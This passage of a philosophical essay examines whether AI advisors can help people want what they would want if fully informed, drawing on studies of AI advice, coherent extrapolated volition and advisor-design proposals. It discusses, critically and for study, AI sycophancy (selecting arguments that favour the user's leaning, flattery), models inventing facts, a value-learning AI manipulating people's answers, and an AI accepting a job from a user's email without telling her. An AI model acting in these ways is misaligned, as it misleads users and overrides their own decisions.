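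In its published guidelines, OpenAI asks its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to default to objectivity, "like a high-integrity human assistant". That rules out an assistant secretly working for the farm's creditors. It is less clear what the guidelines require of an honest assistant with room for only four of the ten facts. A habit of ending on a hopeful note is not an agenda, so the rule against agendas doesn't exclude it. Choosing objectively among the 5,040 possible answers would still require a view of what matters to Dana.

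## What do experiments with AI advice show?

It matters which of the 5,040 possible answers Dana receives only if an answer can change what she wants or does. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how people respond to advice and information from AI systems. They couldn't compare people's choices with those of their informed selves, but their results bear on several assumptions behind full-information accounts and on the objections to those accounts.

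### Do people act on the advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies.

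People followed advice about careers less often than advice about health (64.8 per cent against 73.0 per cent). But they were not reliably more cautious when the advice had larger consequences, was harder to reverse or took longer to carry out.

The data are self-reported, and someone who remembers a pleasant conversation may overstate how far she acted on it. She might also have done the same thing anyway, since a person who asks whether to update her CV has probably already thought of updating it. The hobby group's 59.5 per cent suggests that people readily act on an AI's suggestions, or readily say they do, even when they didn't come for advice. Still, participants would have had to exaggerate a great deal to produce these figures if they had ignored the AI.

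A hedonist would want to know whether the advice left people enjoying life more, and the results were disappointing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the groups no longer differed. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, perhaps because people act on suggestions when their lives are already improving.

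This is weak evidence that the advice was bad. Two or three weeks after deciding to leave her firm, Dana would still be working out her notice. The trial also compared the advice with a chat about hobbies, not with different advice on the same problem.

### What the answer includes and what comes first

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. Some people saw an AI-generated summary that emphasised benefits, others saw one that emphasised harms, and a control group saw no summary. Each kind of summary moved attitudes towards its own side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This left the two groups about half a standard deviation apart, a noticeable but modest difference.

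In conversation, an assistant can also select information to suit the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied whether this pushes people further towards what they already favour. Sycophancy here means flattering users, agreeing with them and giving them mostly arguments for their own side. The researchers gave each of 1,510 US adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money or what tax a person owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

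About 62 per cent of the considerations the models raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices were about one standard deviation apart without a conversation, and talking to the AI narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of 249 experts the economists surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted the gap would widen.

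The averaging rule from the earlier illustration suggests one way this could happen. Suppose Dana's desire ends up at the average pull of the considerations she hears, and 62 per cent of them favour the farm and 38 per cent the city. She ends at 0.62 − 0.38 = +0.24. If she began at +0.5, she is now less keen on the farm, even though most of what she heard favoured it. Someone who began at −0.5 and heard 62 per cent in favour of the city would end at −0.24, and the gap between the two would shrink from 1 to 0.48.

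If 77 per cent of the considerations favoured each person's own side, they would end at +0.54 and −0.54, slightly further apart than they began. In another arm of the experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann told the models to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to about 77 per cent, and the convergence all but vanished. (The starting points in the illustration are arbitrary, so the match shouldn't impress anyone too much.)

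The same instruction made the models more flattering and agreeable, so we can't attribute the change to selection alone. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery or agreement did, but this is only a correlation. The economists suggest that people expect AI systems to take their side, so they discount what they hear. This would explain why the conversations did less to bring people who seldom use AI closer together.

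These results ease the earlier worry that Dana couldn't correct her present wants if an assistant selected facts to suit them. Even a slanted selection included enough opposing information to change people's views. But the results don't show that convergence brought people closer to what they would want if informed. People became more accurate on questions with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, but there is no correct answer to how much to give a stranger. People who leaned in opposite directions on that question may have converged because each learned something, or because the model's answers favoured a middle position. On the grounding reading, fully informed people with different characters may still want quite different things.

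There is less evidence about order. Xu and colleagues placed some summaries at the top of the page and others in the middle. Placing summaries at the top slightly strengthened their effect on attitudes, but made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a larger effect of position. They asked 278 people to judge four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Half the participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and then some actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. The researchers estimated that a summary moved opinions by about 0.9 of a point on a five-point scale when it came first and by about 0.4 when it came second. The actual reviews had about the same influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful,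 even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. If Dana similarly misjudges what has influenced her, she will find it hard to correct for that influence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that whichever source came first anchored people's judgement. That may be right, but their figures measure how far opinions moved just after each source appeared. A summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews it repeats, so a smaller shift doesn't by itself show that the reading order changed people's final opinions.

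Both experiments moved a whole summary without rearranging the facts inside an AI's answer, and no known experiment has rearranged them. For now, the evidence that the order of an assistant's facts would affect Dana's desires comes mostly from order effects that psychologists have found in studies that didn't involve AI.

### How the asker changes the answer

Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o personal details about half of the people it advised, including their answers to questions about the problem they wanted help with. This raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The increase is small, but an assistant that had talked to someone for months would know much more about them than a questionnaire can collect.

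The question itself also gives an assistant information about the user. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies throughout their lives. Average simulated wealth at retirement was around 5 per cent higher with requests written by men than with those written by women. It was higher by a similar amount with requests from people who knew more about finance or had more experience with AI.

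The researchers then added a line such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't mention gender, choosing the gender at random. About two thirds of the difference in how much the model told men and women to hold in shares came from differences in what they wrote. The rest came from the model giving different advice on the same request depending on the stated gender.

This is the same circularity that arises in judging relevance. A full-information account uses information to correct a person's ignorance, but here her ignorance affected the question she asked, and so the information she got. The researchers also wrote a request that set out the person's circumstances in full and mentioned the relevant economic theory, and it produced better advice by that theory's standards. Dana would probably also do better if she asked about the farm as an agricultural economist would, but to do that she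 would already have to know much of what she needs to find out.

Nobody in this study followed the advice, and holding fewer shares isn't necessarily worse for someone who hates risk. Following the advice would also have brought most respondents closer to the theory. The theory describes what a person would choose if she calculated perfectly over her whole life, so its ideal saver resembles the informed self. But the economists have to specify that saver's patience and attitude to risk. An adviser who infers a woman's attitude to risk from her gender treats her as the average woman, much as an assistant that gives every lawyer the same forecast about winter work treats Dana as the average lawyer.

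### The advice people prefer

Rosati's objection implies that people may be unmoved by advice based on concerns they don't share. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested a related idea on 121 people in the US and the UK. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about her values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, with replies from three AI advisors that GPT-5.5 had written. In one dilemma, she must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. If she valued caring for others above achievement, the replies would be:

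- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home and prepare, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants said they would rather ask the advisor that gave the third kind of reply in 40 per cent of cases, the first in 31 per cent and the second in 29 per cent. The preference is modest, since random choice would have given each about 33 per cent. It also weakened when participants had to pick an advisor for new tasks without seeing what it would say. They declined all three advisors in 12 per cent of cases when they needed someone to consult, but in 38 per cent when the advisor would act on their behalf.

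These choices fit the idea that people can accept unwelcome advice if it starts from something they care about. Joan might listen to an advisor who told her to be more tactful in order to serve the fearless honesty she admires, perhaps on the grounds that friends who feel attacked stop telling her the truth. However, the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant favoured, so some people who chose the advisor that "disagreed" with them may in fact have agreed with it.

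When the researchers made the replies, GPT-5.5 could argue for either option from either value. An assistant could presumably do the same with Dana's love of her parents, arguing for the farm, or for the law because a partner's salary would pay off their debts. Reasons drawn from her own values make the advice less alien to her, but they don't show that her informed self would give it.

People's approval is also an uncertain guide to how much advice helps them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice to judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Without knowing who had written the replies, the judges ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But they were guessing about the benefit, because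 nobody followed the advice. In the British trial, GPT-4o's advice produced no lasting gain. The two studies dealt with different problems, so they don't contradict each other, but people can evidently think better of advice than its effects justify.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people whether each of 40 claims was true, and let them request advice in one of eight styles. Because the questions had correct answers, the researchers could check whether the advice worked. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points and prompted many participants to reflect more, but participants ranked it only third among the styles. Their favourite style, which surrounded the key fact with loosely related context, produced no reliable gain in accuracy. People became more confident with every style, including those that didn't make them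 more accurate.

The details are less certain than the general point. The styles in the middle of the ranking scored too close together to separate statistically, and elsewhere the paper reports that a plain statement of the key fact improved accuracy the most. The researchers wrote the advice by hand and tested each style on only five claims. Nearly two thirds of the claims were false, so any style that made people suspicious would have improved their scores. Even so, a company that chose the style people liked most would have picked one that didn't reliably help them.

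### When the facts are wrong

If Dana believes a figure the assistant invented for the earnings of farms like her parents', she is in the same position as the woman reaching for the glass of bleach. No version of the account works when the information is false. On the grounding reading, her new desire isn't an informed one, and on the tracking reading, it is poor evidence of her good. Sobel's rationale fails too, because the farm she now wants, with those earnings, doesn't exist. Luettgau and colleagues screened GPT-4o's replies for harmful advice and found very little, but replies that passed the screen could still have been false.

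A model can also invent an answer because it lacks the information to give a correct one. Sabouri and colleagues warn that a confident reply in such cases can mislead people more than no reply would.

Suppose two models can each answer 80 of Dana's 100 questions correctly. If one gives wrong answers to 12 of the other 20, while the other gives one wrong answer and responds "I don't know" to the remaining 19, her choice of model could matter more than the order in which either presents the facts. Questions about her parents' farm may also be among those a model is least likely to be able to answer, since the farm's accounts are probably on paper in her parents' house.

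### Following advice, feeling better and wanting

Even if Dana's assistant never guesses, and she follows its advice and feels better, she may still not want what she would want if informed. She might resign because the assistant sounded confident, without any change in her desires. Or she might come to want the farm, with a very accurate picture of it, but never move because her parents have sold it. A survey of who followed the advice would count the resignation as a success and the change of heart as a failure.

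Feeling better also doesn't show that a person wants what she would want if informed. Reassurance would comfort Dana whichever life she chose, and learning about the debts would upset her even if it led her to want what her informed self wants. The people who felt worse after 20 minutes with GPT-4o may have been facing something they had avoided. Even lasting enjoyment wouldn't show that Dana had informed desires, since the contented pig has lasting enjoyment too.

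An experiment could get closer by measuring desires directly. Researchers could list many true facts about a decision people really face, then give half the participants one selection of those facts and the other half a different selection. They would ask everyone what they wanted, supply the missing facts, and ask again. If the two groups differed at first but agreed at the end, the selection had mattered only because it was incomplete. If they still disagreed once everyone had the same facts, the presentation would have shaped what they wanted *when informed*, at least about the facts on the list. Xu and colleagues could have tried a small version of this by showing each group the other group's summary at the end and asking about their attitudes again.

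## Could an AI work out the informed verdict without changing the person?

Whatever the assistant tells Dana may change what she wants. An AI could avoid this by giving the information to a model of Dana instead, and predicting what she would want if she had it. The AI could then report its prediction or act on it. This is extrapolation, and people do a little of it every day. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who asks a friend to fetch orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. The friend brings the lemonade, guessing that the person would have asked for it if they had known what was there.

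### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed extrapolation as a goal for an AI far more intelligent than any human. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands Fred box A has followed his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

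Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would still want that prevented, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree about them. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, from which people could choose a quite different arrangement.

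The one-person version, which crazy88 and their co-author call Personal CEV, is based only on what Dana would want. Arbital lists three changes to a single mind: it would know more facts, consider more arguments and understand itself better, perhaps with more self-control. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses a similar idea as a formula. Let *U*(*w*) be how good Dana would judge an outcome *w* to be after an ideal process of reflection. The AI looks for the action with the highest expected *U*.

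Suppose the AI predicts that the informed Dana would give a thriving farm 80 points, a failing farm 20 and a career in law 60, and that the farm has a 60 per cent chance of thriving. The farm's expected score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, so the AI favours law. If the informed Dana would give a failing farm 35 points instead, the farm's expected score rises to 62 and the AI favours the farm. A bank could check the 60 per cent estimate against the record of similar farms, but nobody can observe whether the informed Dana would give a failing farm 20 points or 35.

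### How an AI might make the prediction

In a comment under the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky explained why this approach appeals to AI designers. He imagined a philosophy student advising a programmer to make a chess program play "good moves". The advice is useless until someone defines a good move in terms a program can compute, such as a move that leads to a win whatever the opponent does. No real computer can search every line of play, but with this definition the programmer still knows what to approximate. Full-information accounts seemed to offer a similar definition of what is good for people.

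Applied to the woman with the glass of bleach, the procedure he sketched goes like this:

1. The AI observes her and builds a model that predicts her decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that she will drink from the glass.
2. The AI separates what she wants for its own sake (water) from what she believes (that the glass contains it).
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own, which are more accurate.
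4. It runs the model again, and the model now leaves the glass alone and looks for water.

The order of the facts doesn't matter here, because the AI replaces all the beliefs at once. The second step is the hard one. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and he doubted that correcting the model's beliefs or running it forward in time would be enough. Dana's wish for the farm is partly a belief about summers, partly a liking for the outdoors and partly something she hasn't worked out yet, so she has no list of fixed ends that the AI could leave alone while it corrected her beliefs. If information would change the wish, the AI has to predict how.

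The AI also needs evidence about Dana, and collecting it may change her. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes how an AI that learns people's values by questioning them could manipulate the answers. It could ask when they were tired, use ambiguous words or choose hypothetical cases that produced the replies it wanted. Armstrong had deliberate manipulation in mind, but a badly timed question could have the same effect by accident. The AI could read Dana's old emails instead, but it would learn much more about her as a lawyer than about how she would take to farming.

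### Finding out what is good without defining it

crazy88 and the co-author think that Personal CEV can survive some objections that would sink a full-information account, because it is meant to find out what is good for someone and not to define it. They want it to help an early AI decide what kind of superintelligence to create, so that people end up with what Yudkowsky called a "Nice Place to Live". An AI that misjudged a few unusual lives might still manage this.

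Even so, on the grounding reading the AI is estimating what Dana-Plus would want, and no method can do that accurately if what she would want is indeterminate. In one way the method has to be more exact than the definition, because an AI that Dana consults this spring has to give some reply, even if the definition of her good never settles the choice between the farm and the law.

It could reply that it has no verdict, which is what Yudkowsky wanted in such cases. His AI was supposed to stop and call a programmer, rather than guess, when the volition it was extrapolating became too chaotic. He named two sources of chaos:

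- *Spread* is unpredictability. The AI can't tell which of several things the person would want, or there may be no definite answer.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. The person described earlier who would regret both marrying and staying single is muddled in this sense.

He also used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. If Dana would give up the farm as soon as she heard about the debts, the distance is short. It is longer for Joan, who would need years of education in other people's feelings before she saw the point of tact. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to listen to warnings from distant selves but to be much slower to follow their positive instructions. This seems sensible for Dana too. "Don't sign that loan" can be useful advice even if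 she couldn't follow the reasons for it, but following the advice to "become a farmer" would mean building her life on reasons she didn't understand.

### A parliament of simulated selves

To show that Personal CEV might escape most of Sobel's objections, crazy88 and the co-author adapt an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. For Dana, it would work roughly as follows:

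1. The AI takes Dana as she was or will be at several times, perhaps at 25, today and at 50.
2. From each of these starting points, it simulates several Danas who develop along different paths. One farms for ten years, another becomes a partner and a third teaches.
3. It appoints some of these Danas to a parliament.
4. The members vote on the actual Dana's choices and make trades. One who cares most about her parents might support the law in return for long summers at the farm.

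| Sobel's objection | How the parliament fares |
|---|---|
| Informed selves from different times give conflicting advice | Voting and trading combine their views |
| Someone who recalls many lives can't judge each as she lived it | The objection doesn't arise, because no member lives many lives and then recalls them |
| Living all those lives might drive her mad | It avoids the sequence of lives, though some single lives might drive a member mad |
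| The informed self may think the actual one better off dead | It has no clear answer |

The first answer has three problems. Somebody still has to decide how many seats the younger Danas get, and that decision determines how much weight what matters to her at 25 gets relative to what matters to her at 50. If most of her possible lives would drive her mad, seats drawn at random could produce what the two writers call "a vote by the mad". And a simulation accurate enough to be useful might be a person whom the AI ought not to mistreat or switch off.

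The rules for trading can make the last objection worse. A 2023 note on Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in Bostrom's original proposal, in which a randomly chosen member decides alone if the members fail to agree. Suppose that one member in a hundred despises Dana's life and wants to ruin it. The other members value a decent life for Dana at +1 and a ruined one at −100. Without a deal, each of them expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do better to accept a deal worth 0 to them, so the hostile member could demand nearly everything. This threat would disappear if failing to agree left Dana's life as it is.

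A reader's comment on the same page suggests a partial remedy for the contempt itself. If the simulated selves had only the knowledge and skills Dana could acquire with enough time, they would regard her as misinformed rather than hopeless. They could also tell her how to improve her life, which an advisor who had known unattainable perfection could not do.

### Carlsmith's circle

The parliament needs rules, and Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) asks where such rules could come from. Carlsmith, who had leaned towards the grounding reading, considers three ways to choose the right idealization.

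- It could be right whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the obvious candidate, but a Dana who knows everything must still weigh independence against her parents' happiness, and no fact tells her how.
- It could be the idealization that the actual Dana favours. But she may be torn about this as well, and if her present preference settles the matter, she can't be mistaken about it.
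- It could be the one that an idealized Dana would favour, but then we need to know which idealized Dana. A club has the same problem if it tries to choose the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

Requiring the idealized Dana to approve of how she was idealized doesn't help, because a brainwashed Dana might be grateful for the brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. On the grounding reading, nothing independent of her wants settles which description is right, but the AI must still decide whether its simulated altruist reads the book.

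Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate mirrored machines and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, and he sees no obvious reason to give that up for the machines. He thinks agreement among his informed selves can still guide him. Hardly any of them, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisors and thinks he has to choose which to trust. He could reject their advice even if they all agreed.

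A full-information theorist can grant that Dana is free to ignore Dana-Plus, just as she is free to drink the bleach, but her freedom doesn't make either choice good for her. Carlsmith has a stronger argument about the informed self's own position. If Dana-Plus asks what she should want, she can't find the answer by asking what she would want if she were fully informed, because she already is. At some point one of the Danas has to make up her mind, and the AI is predicting how she would do that.

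### Small steps

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make idealized reflection precise enough to serve as an AI's goal. He didn't consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. In a reply to Carlsmith, he agreed that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of the good. He still defended it as a useful guide, provided the idealization proceeds in small steps and each self endorses the next step before taking it.

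Dana might begin by trusting a version of herself who has slept well and read the farm's accounts. That Dana might then decide to hear from former lawyers who farm, and would choose the next step after hearing them. An AI could simulate the sequence and stop at the first step that the current Dana refused. The brainwashed Dana's gratitude no longer counts, because the approval has to come from the Dana who hasn't yet changed. Carlsmith accepted this as a reasonable version to defer to.

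Christiano expected the method to lose much of its value after the first few steps, once they had dealt with the most obvious problems. He also conceded that even simple steps involve value judgements, since an early one can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Errors may also accumulate. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading Dana astray, and no later step corrects the mistake, the chance that all 20 steps go right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. For three steps, the chance is about 86 per cent.

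### Which informed Dana should have authority?

A democratic parliament of informed selves is fair to all of them, but it isn't obvious why Dana should owe them fairness, since most of them will never exist. The AI could instead appoint one informed Dana as a trustee to decide for the actual Dana. The Dana who has taken a few endorsed steps is a natural choice, because the actual Dana would recognise her. But a trustee has to act for someone's good, so Shemmer's complaint about making Railton's advisor benevolent applies to her too.

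The remaining option is to let the actual Dana hear from several informed selves and choose freely among them. Carlsmith's view leads to this option, which best respects her independence but gives the final decision to the least informed Dana. That matters less if the others have told her about the debts, but she may still pick the advisor who flatters her hopes.

Some recent writers on AI reject the search for an authoritative informed self. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises the assumption that an idealised, hypothetical state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to help people flourish without assuming that their flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Dana could accept either position and still consult the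 farm's accounts, since she can want better information without believing that it leads to a final verdict.

### Order dependence inside the prediction

To predict how information would change Dana's desires, the AI must decide what each simulated Dana learns first, how vividly she learns it, and what she does between lessons. The assistant faced the same choices when it spoke to Dana, but she can't see the AI make them in the simulation.

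If each simulated Dana learns all ten facts about the farm and the city under the halfway rule, exactly half of the 3,628,800 possible orders end on a farm fact and so leave her in favour of the farm. If the AI fills an 11-seat parliament by drawing orders at random, the farm wins half the time, and one side gets at least eight seats in about 23 per cent of parliaments. "Eight of your eleven informed selves would choose the farm" would sound to Dana like a discovery about herself, although another random draw might have reversed the result.

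Simulation does have an advantage here, because Dana can hear the facts for the first time only once, while the AI can restart its model of her and try thousands of orders. It would then find that her informed selves divide about evenly, and it could tell her so. It would still have to choose among the earlier replies to order dependence: average the results, keep only the conclusions that hold in every order, or accept that there is no answer.

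Agreement among the simulated Danas doesn't make their verdict reliable if the AI chose their paths badly. They would all favour the city if it always presented the risks last, as a prudent advisor might, and the farm if it always ended on a hopeful note. Yudkowsky allowed designers to try a different order of evaluation if their first method produced no coherent answer, but only within a small range of alternatives, and he forbade them to force an agreement that didn't exist.

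Arbital illustrates the problem with pizza toppings. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help her would be to predict what she would ask for if someone explained that her preferences are circular. If the prediction depends heavily on how the explanation is worded, Arbital recommends a simpler approach, such as letting her choose the topping and making sure it isn't poisonous. For Dana, that would mean checking the facts about the farm and leaving the choice to her.

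### A verdict she did not reach

Suppose the AI simulates many paths and reports that 78 per cent of the informed Danas would choose the law. Dana can ask an accountant about the debts, but she has no obvious way to check this figure, because she can't ask Dana-Plus. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, says that we can check the accuracy of an AI's statements against the world today but can't check the output of coherent extrapolated volition.

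Researchers could test a small part of the method by having the AI predict what 1,000 people will want after reading some new facts about a decision, then showing them the facts and checking the predictions. If the AI is right about 850 of them, it can predict the effects of modest amounts of information, which would support using it for the first few steps. But nobody in the test would become fully informed, so the results couldn't show that the AI is right about Dana-Plus.

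Dana could also judge the verdict by her reaction to it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome for humanity and answer only yes or no. But he also imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, many of whom would have recoiled from changes that we regard as progress. Dana may recoil because she has spotted a mistake, but she may also be reacting as those Americans would have, or may like the verdict only because the AI described it well.

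Telling Dana the verdict may also undo the benefit of having left her alone, because hearing it may make her want what it predicts, as in Lang's interference problem. The AI could avoid this by acting without telling her, for instance by accepting the partnership from her email account. Yudkowsky thought that no human friend should go that far. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering. He believed that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but Dana would presumably have no reason to make that exception for her assistant unless it could predict her much better than her friends can.

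He thought that even with a superintelligence to consult, people should work out their own philosophies and not put their questions to their extrapolated volition. Otherwise, they might receive the reply "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." If Dana came to settle every hard question by asking her assistant, an accurate model of her would predict that, given all the facts about the farm, she would ask the assistant what to do.

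## How can an AI advisor limit its own influence on the result?

Even if Dana wants only facts from her assistant, not a verdict, the way it presents them can change what she wants. Its developers can't remove this influence entirely, because an advisor with no effect on her thinking would be of no use to her. But they can try to reduce the part that comes from how the assistant habitually selects and orders facts. Several recent proposals would help with this, though each addresses only some of the objections to full-information accounts.

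### Giving reasons on both sides

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", a continuing exchange in which the advisor and the user must both give reasons. The advisor contributes its record of what the user has said and done, and she contributes introspection and her experience of life outside the conversation. Lang wants the advisor to have more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for her. He offers this design as an answer to the Anchoring Problem, the question of whether an advisor should keep to a user's earlier values or follow her latest ones.

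Suppose Dana said in January that she wanted above all to work on the land, and says in March that she no longer does. The advisor expects people to keep their values unless something has changed, so it asks her what happened. She only has to show that she really has changed her mind, not that the law is a better life. The more abrupt, important and poorly explained the change, the more evidence the advisor asks for. It must also explain its own doubts, and it can't veto her choice. If neither of them can tell what has happened, it leaves its model of her unchanged and waits.

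This partly answers Rosati's objection, because the advice starts from values Dana recognises and she takes part in revising them. But it introduces its own order effect, because Dana needs a reason to give up whichever value she states first. If she had first consulted the advisor after a good week at the firm, she would have had to justify wanting the farm instead. Under a fairer rule, she would need less justification for a view she formed after learning more.

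Lang also suggests that advisors should be "influentially conservative" unless the user chooses otherwise. They would communicate in plain text and state facts in the least biasing way they can. That would deal with most of the influences Brandt excluded, but an advisor could still select facts that favor one side.

### Queloz's objection and Lang's answer

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz had already questioned how far an AI can deliberate for someone. His *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* contrasts practical questions with questions about a subject like geography, where truths fit together and everyone should believe the same things. Truths about what to do fit together less well, so more depends on the person deciding. Queloz later objected that a personalized model tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang replies that this objection applies only to advisors that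 dictate an answer, and that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user.

Queloz's commentary on Lang's proposal, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), makes a more political criticism. It draws on the liberalism of fear, a view associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar, which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. Queloz fears that somebody will use these advisors to manipulate the people who rely on them. Even if the advisor and the user must both give reasons, the advisor has an advantage. If Dana says that she no longer cares about the land, the advisor can answer that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she has no comparable record to consult.

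Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that once his advisor has a user, it takes in information only from her, so third parties have almost no way to steer it. He treats making companies keep to the design as a separate and difficult problem, but that problem is much of what worried Queloz. Dana also needs facts that she can't supply herself, such as what farm loans cost. The advisor has to get these from its training or from outside sources, and either way other people have influenced which facts it gets.

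Lang thinks that evidence as strong as the 132 occasions *should* be hard to resist. If 30 of Dana's closest friends and relatives all remembered her wanting the farm, or her own diary showed it, she would rightly take that seriously. This is a fair reply about what she used to want, but it is less convincing about what she would want if informed, since all 132 occasions may date from before she knew about the debts. Also, the 30 people would each decide what to remind her of, whereas a single advisor chooses all the reminders.

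Queloz also objects that personalized advice takes the politics out of people's aspirations by turning unjust conditions into problems for each person to solve privately. Suppose Dana wants to leave the law mainly because her firm expects everyone to work until midnight. An advisor that asks only about her aspirations may help her endure the hours or escape them without ever mentioning that she and her colleagues could try to change them. Lang answers that this depends on the user, since someone with political aspirations would get help with those. But Dana may lack such aspirations only because nobody has suggested that the hours could change, in which case the advisor has left out one of her options.

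Queloz proposes three constraints on these advisors: they should put preventing domination first, follow norms that the public can contest, and recognise civic burdens that individuals can't adjust to suit themselves. Lang accepts the first two, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. He rejects the third if it means pushing political beliefs on users who don't share them, because the advisor would no longer be personalized.

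Contestable norms could help with selection. If a company published a rule such as "put the risks last", users who had received quite different answers could still argue about the same rule. Koralus feared that users would lose this shared target for criticism. But publishing the rule wouldn't show which order was right.

### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus wants assistants to help people mainly by raising questions. He argues that a question can change someone's mind and leave the new opinion entirely her own, no matter who asked it. If the assistant asks Dana who would feed the animals when she was ill, and she realises she has no idea, her doubt comes from her own thinking about the farm, unlike a doubt she picked up from a gloomy adjective.

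The aim is what Koralus calls *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she could still stand by it whichever questions she considered, within an appropriate range. His example is a man in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He hasn't thought about it much, but he would choose the same meal if he did. If the delivery app shows him what is most popular today, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, even though the app has given him no false information and removed no options. He would not stand by that choice on reflection.

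Koralus models the assistant on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions and lets them reach their own conclusions. Students often can't tell what the tutor believes. But the tutor's beliefs do guide which questions come up, and Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate people too. He therefore requires that the assistant also be seeking the truth. He would base the choice of questions on what he calls inquiry complexes, structured sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers has come to regard as important. Dana's might come from farmers, agricultural accountants and people who have changed careers.

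Such a list makes judging relevance less circular, because it doesn't depend entirely on what Dana already cares about. She would hear about loneliness even if she had asked only about money. But the list depends on whose community supplies it. Farmers and law partners would presumably write different ones, and Koralus concedes that nobody can ever fully settle which questions are appropriate.

His proposal also doesn't specify the order of the questions. If Dana would choose the farm after one order and the law after another, her judgement is not in equilibrium in any useful sense, but a tutor who uses only one order may never find this out.

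### What current models leave unasked

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers a more practical proposal. In this exploratory note, a researcher drafted wording for the documents that tell AI models how to behave. Under this wording, an assistant should look beyond the question as the user has put it and consider whether she has other options and whether she needs to decide quickly, alone and with the information she has. If the assistant thinks she has overlooked something important, it should say so openly and mark the point as separate from what she asked. It should still give a recommendation if she wants one and it knows enough.

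The researcher tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared their answers with the ones he or she had hoped for:

- The head of an AI company is deciding whether to pause development after worrying test results. The models mostly gave overly detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the decision was being made or mentioned likely biases.
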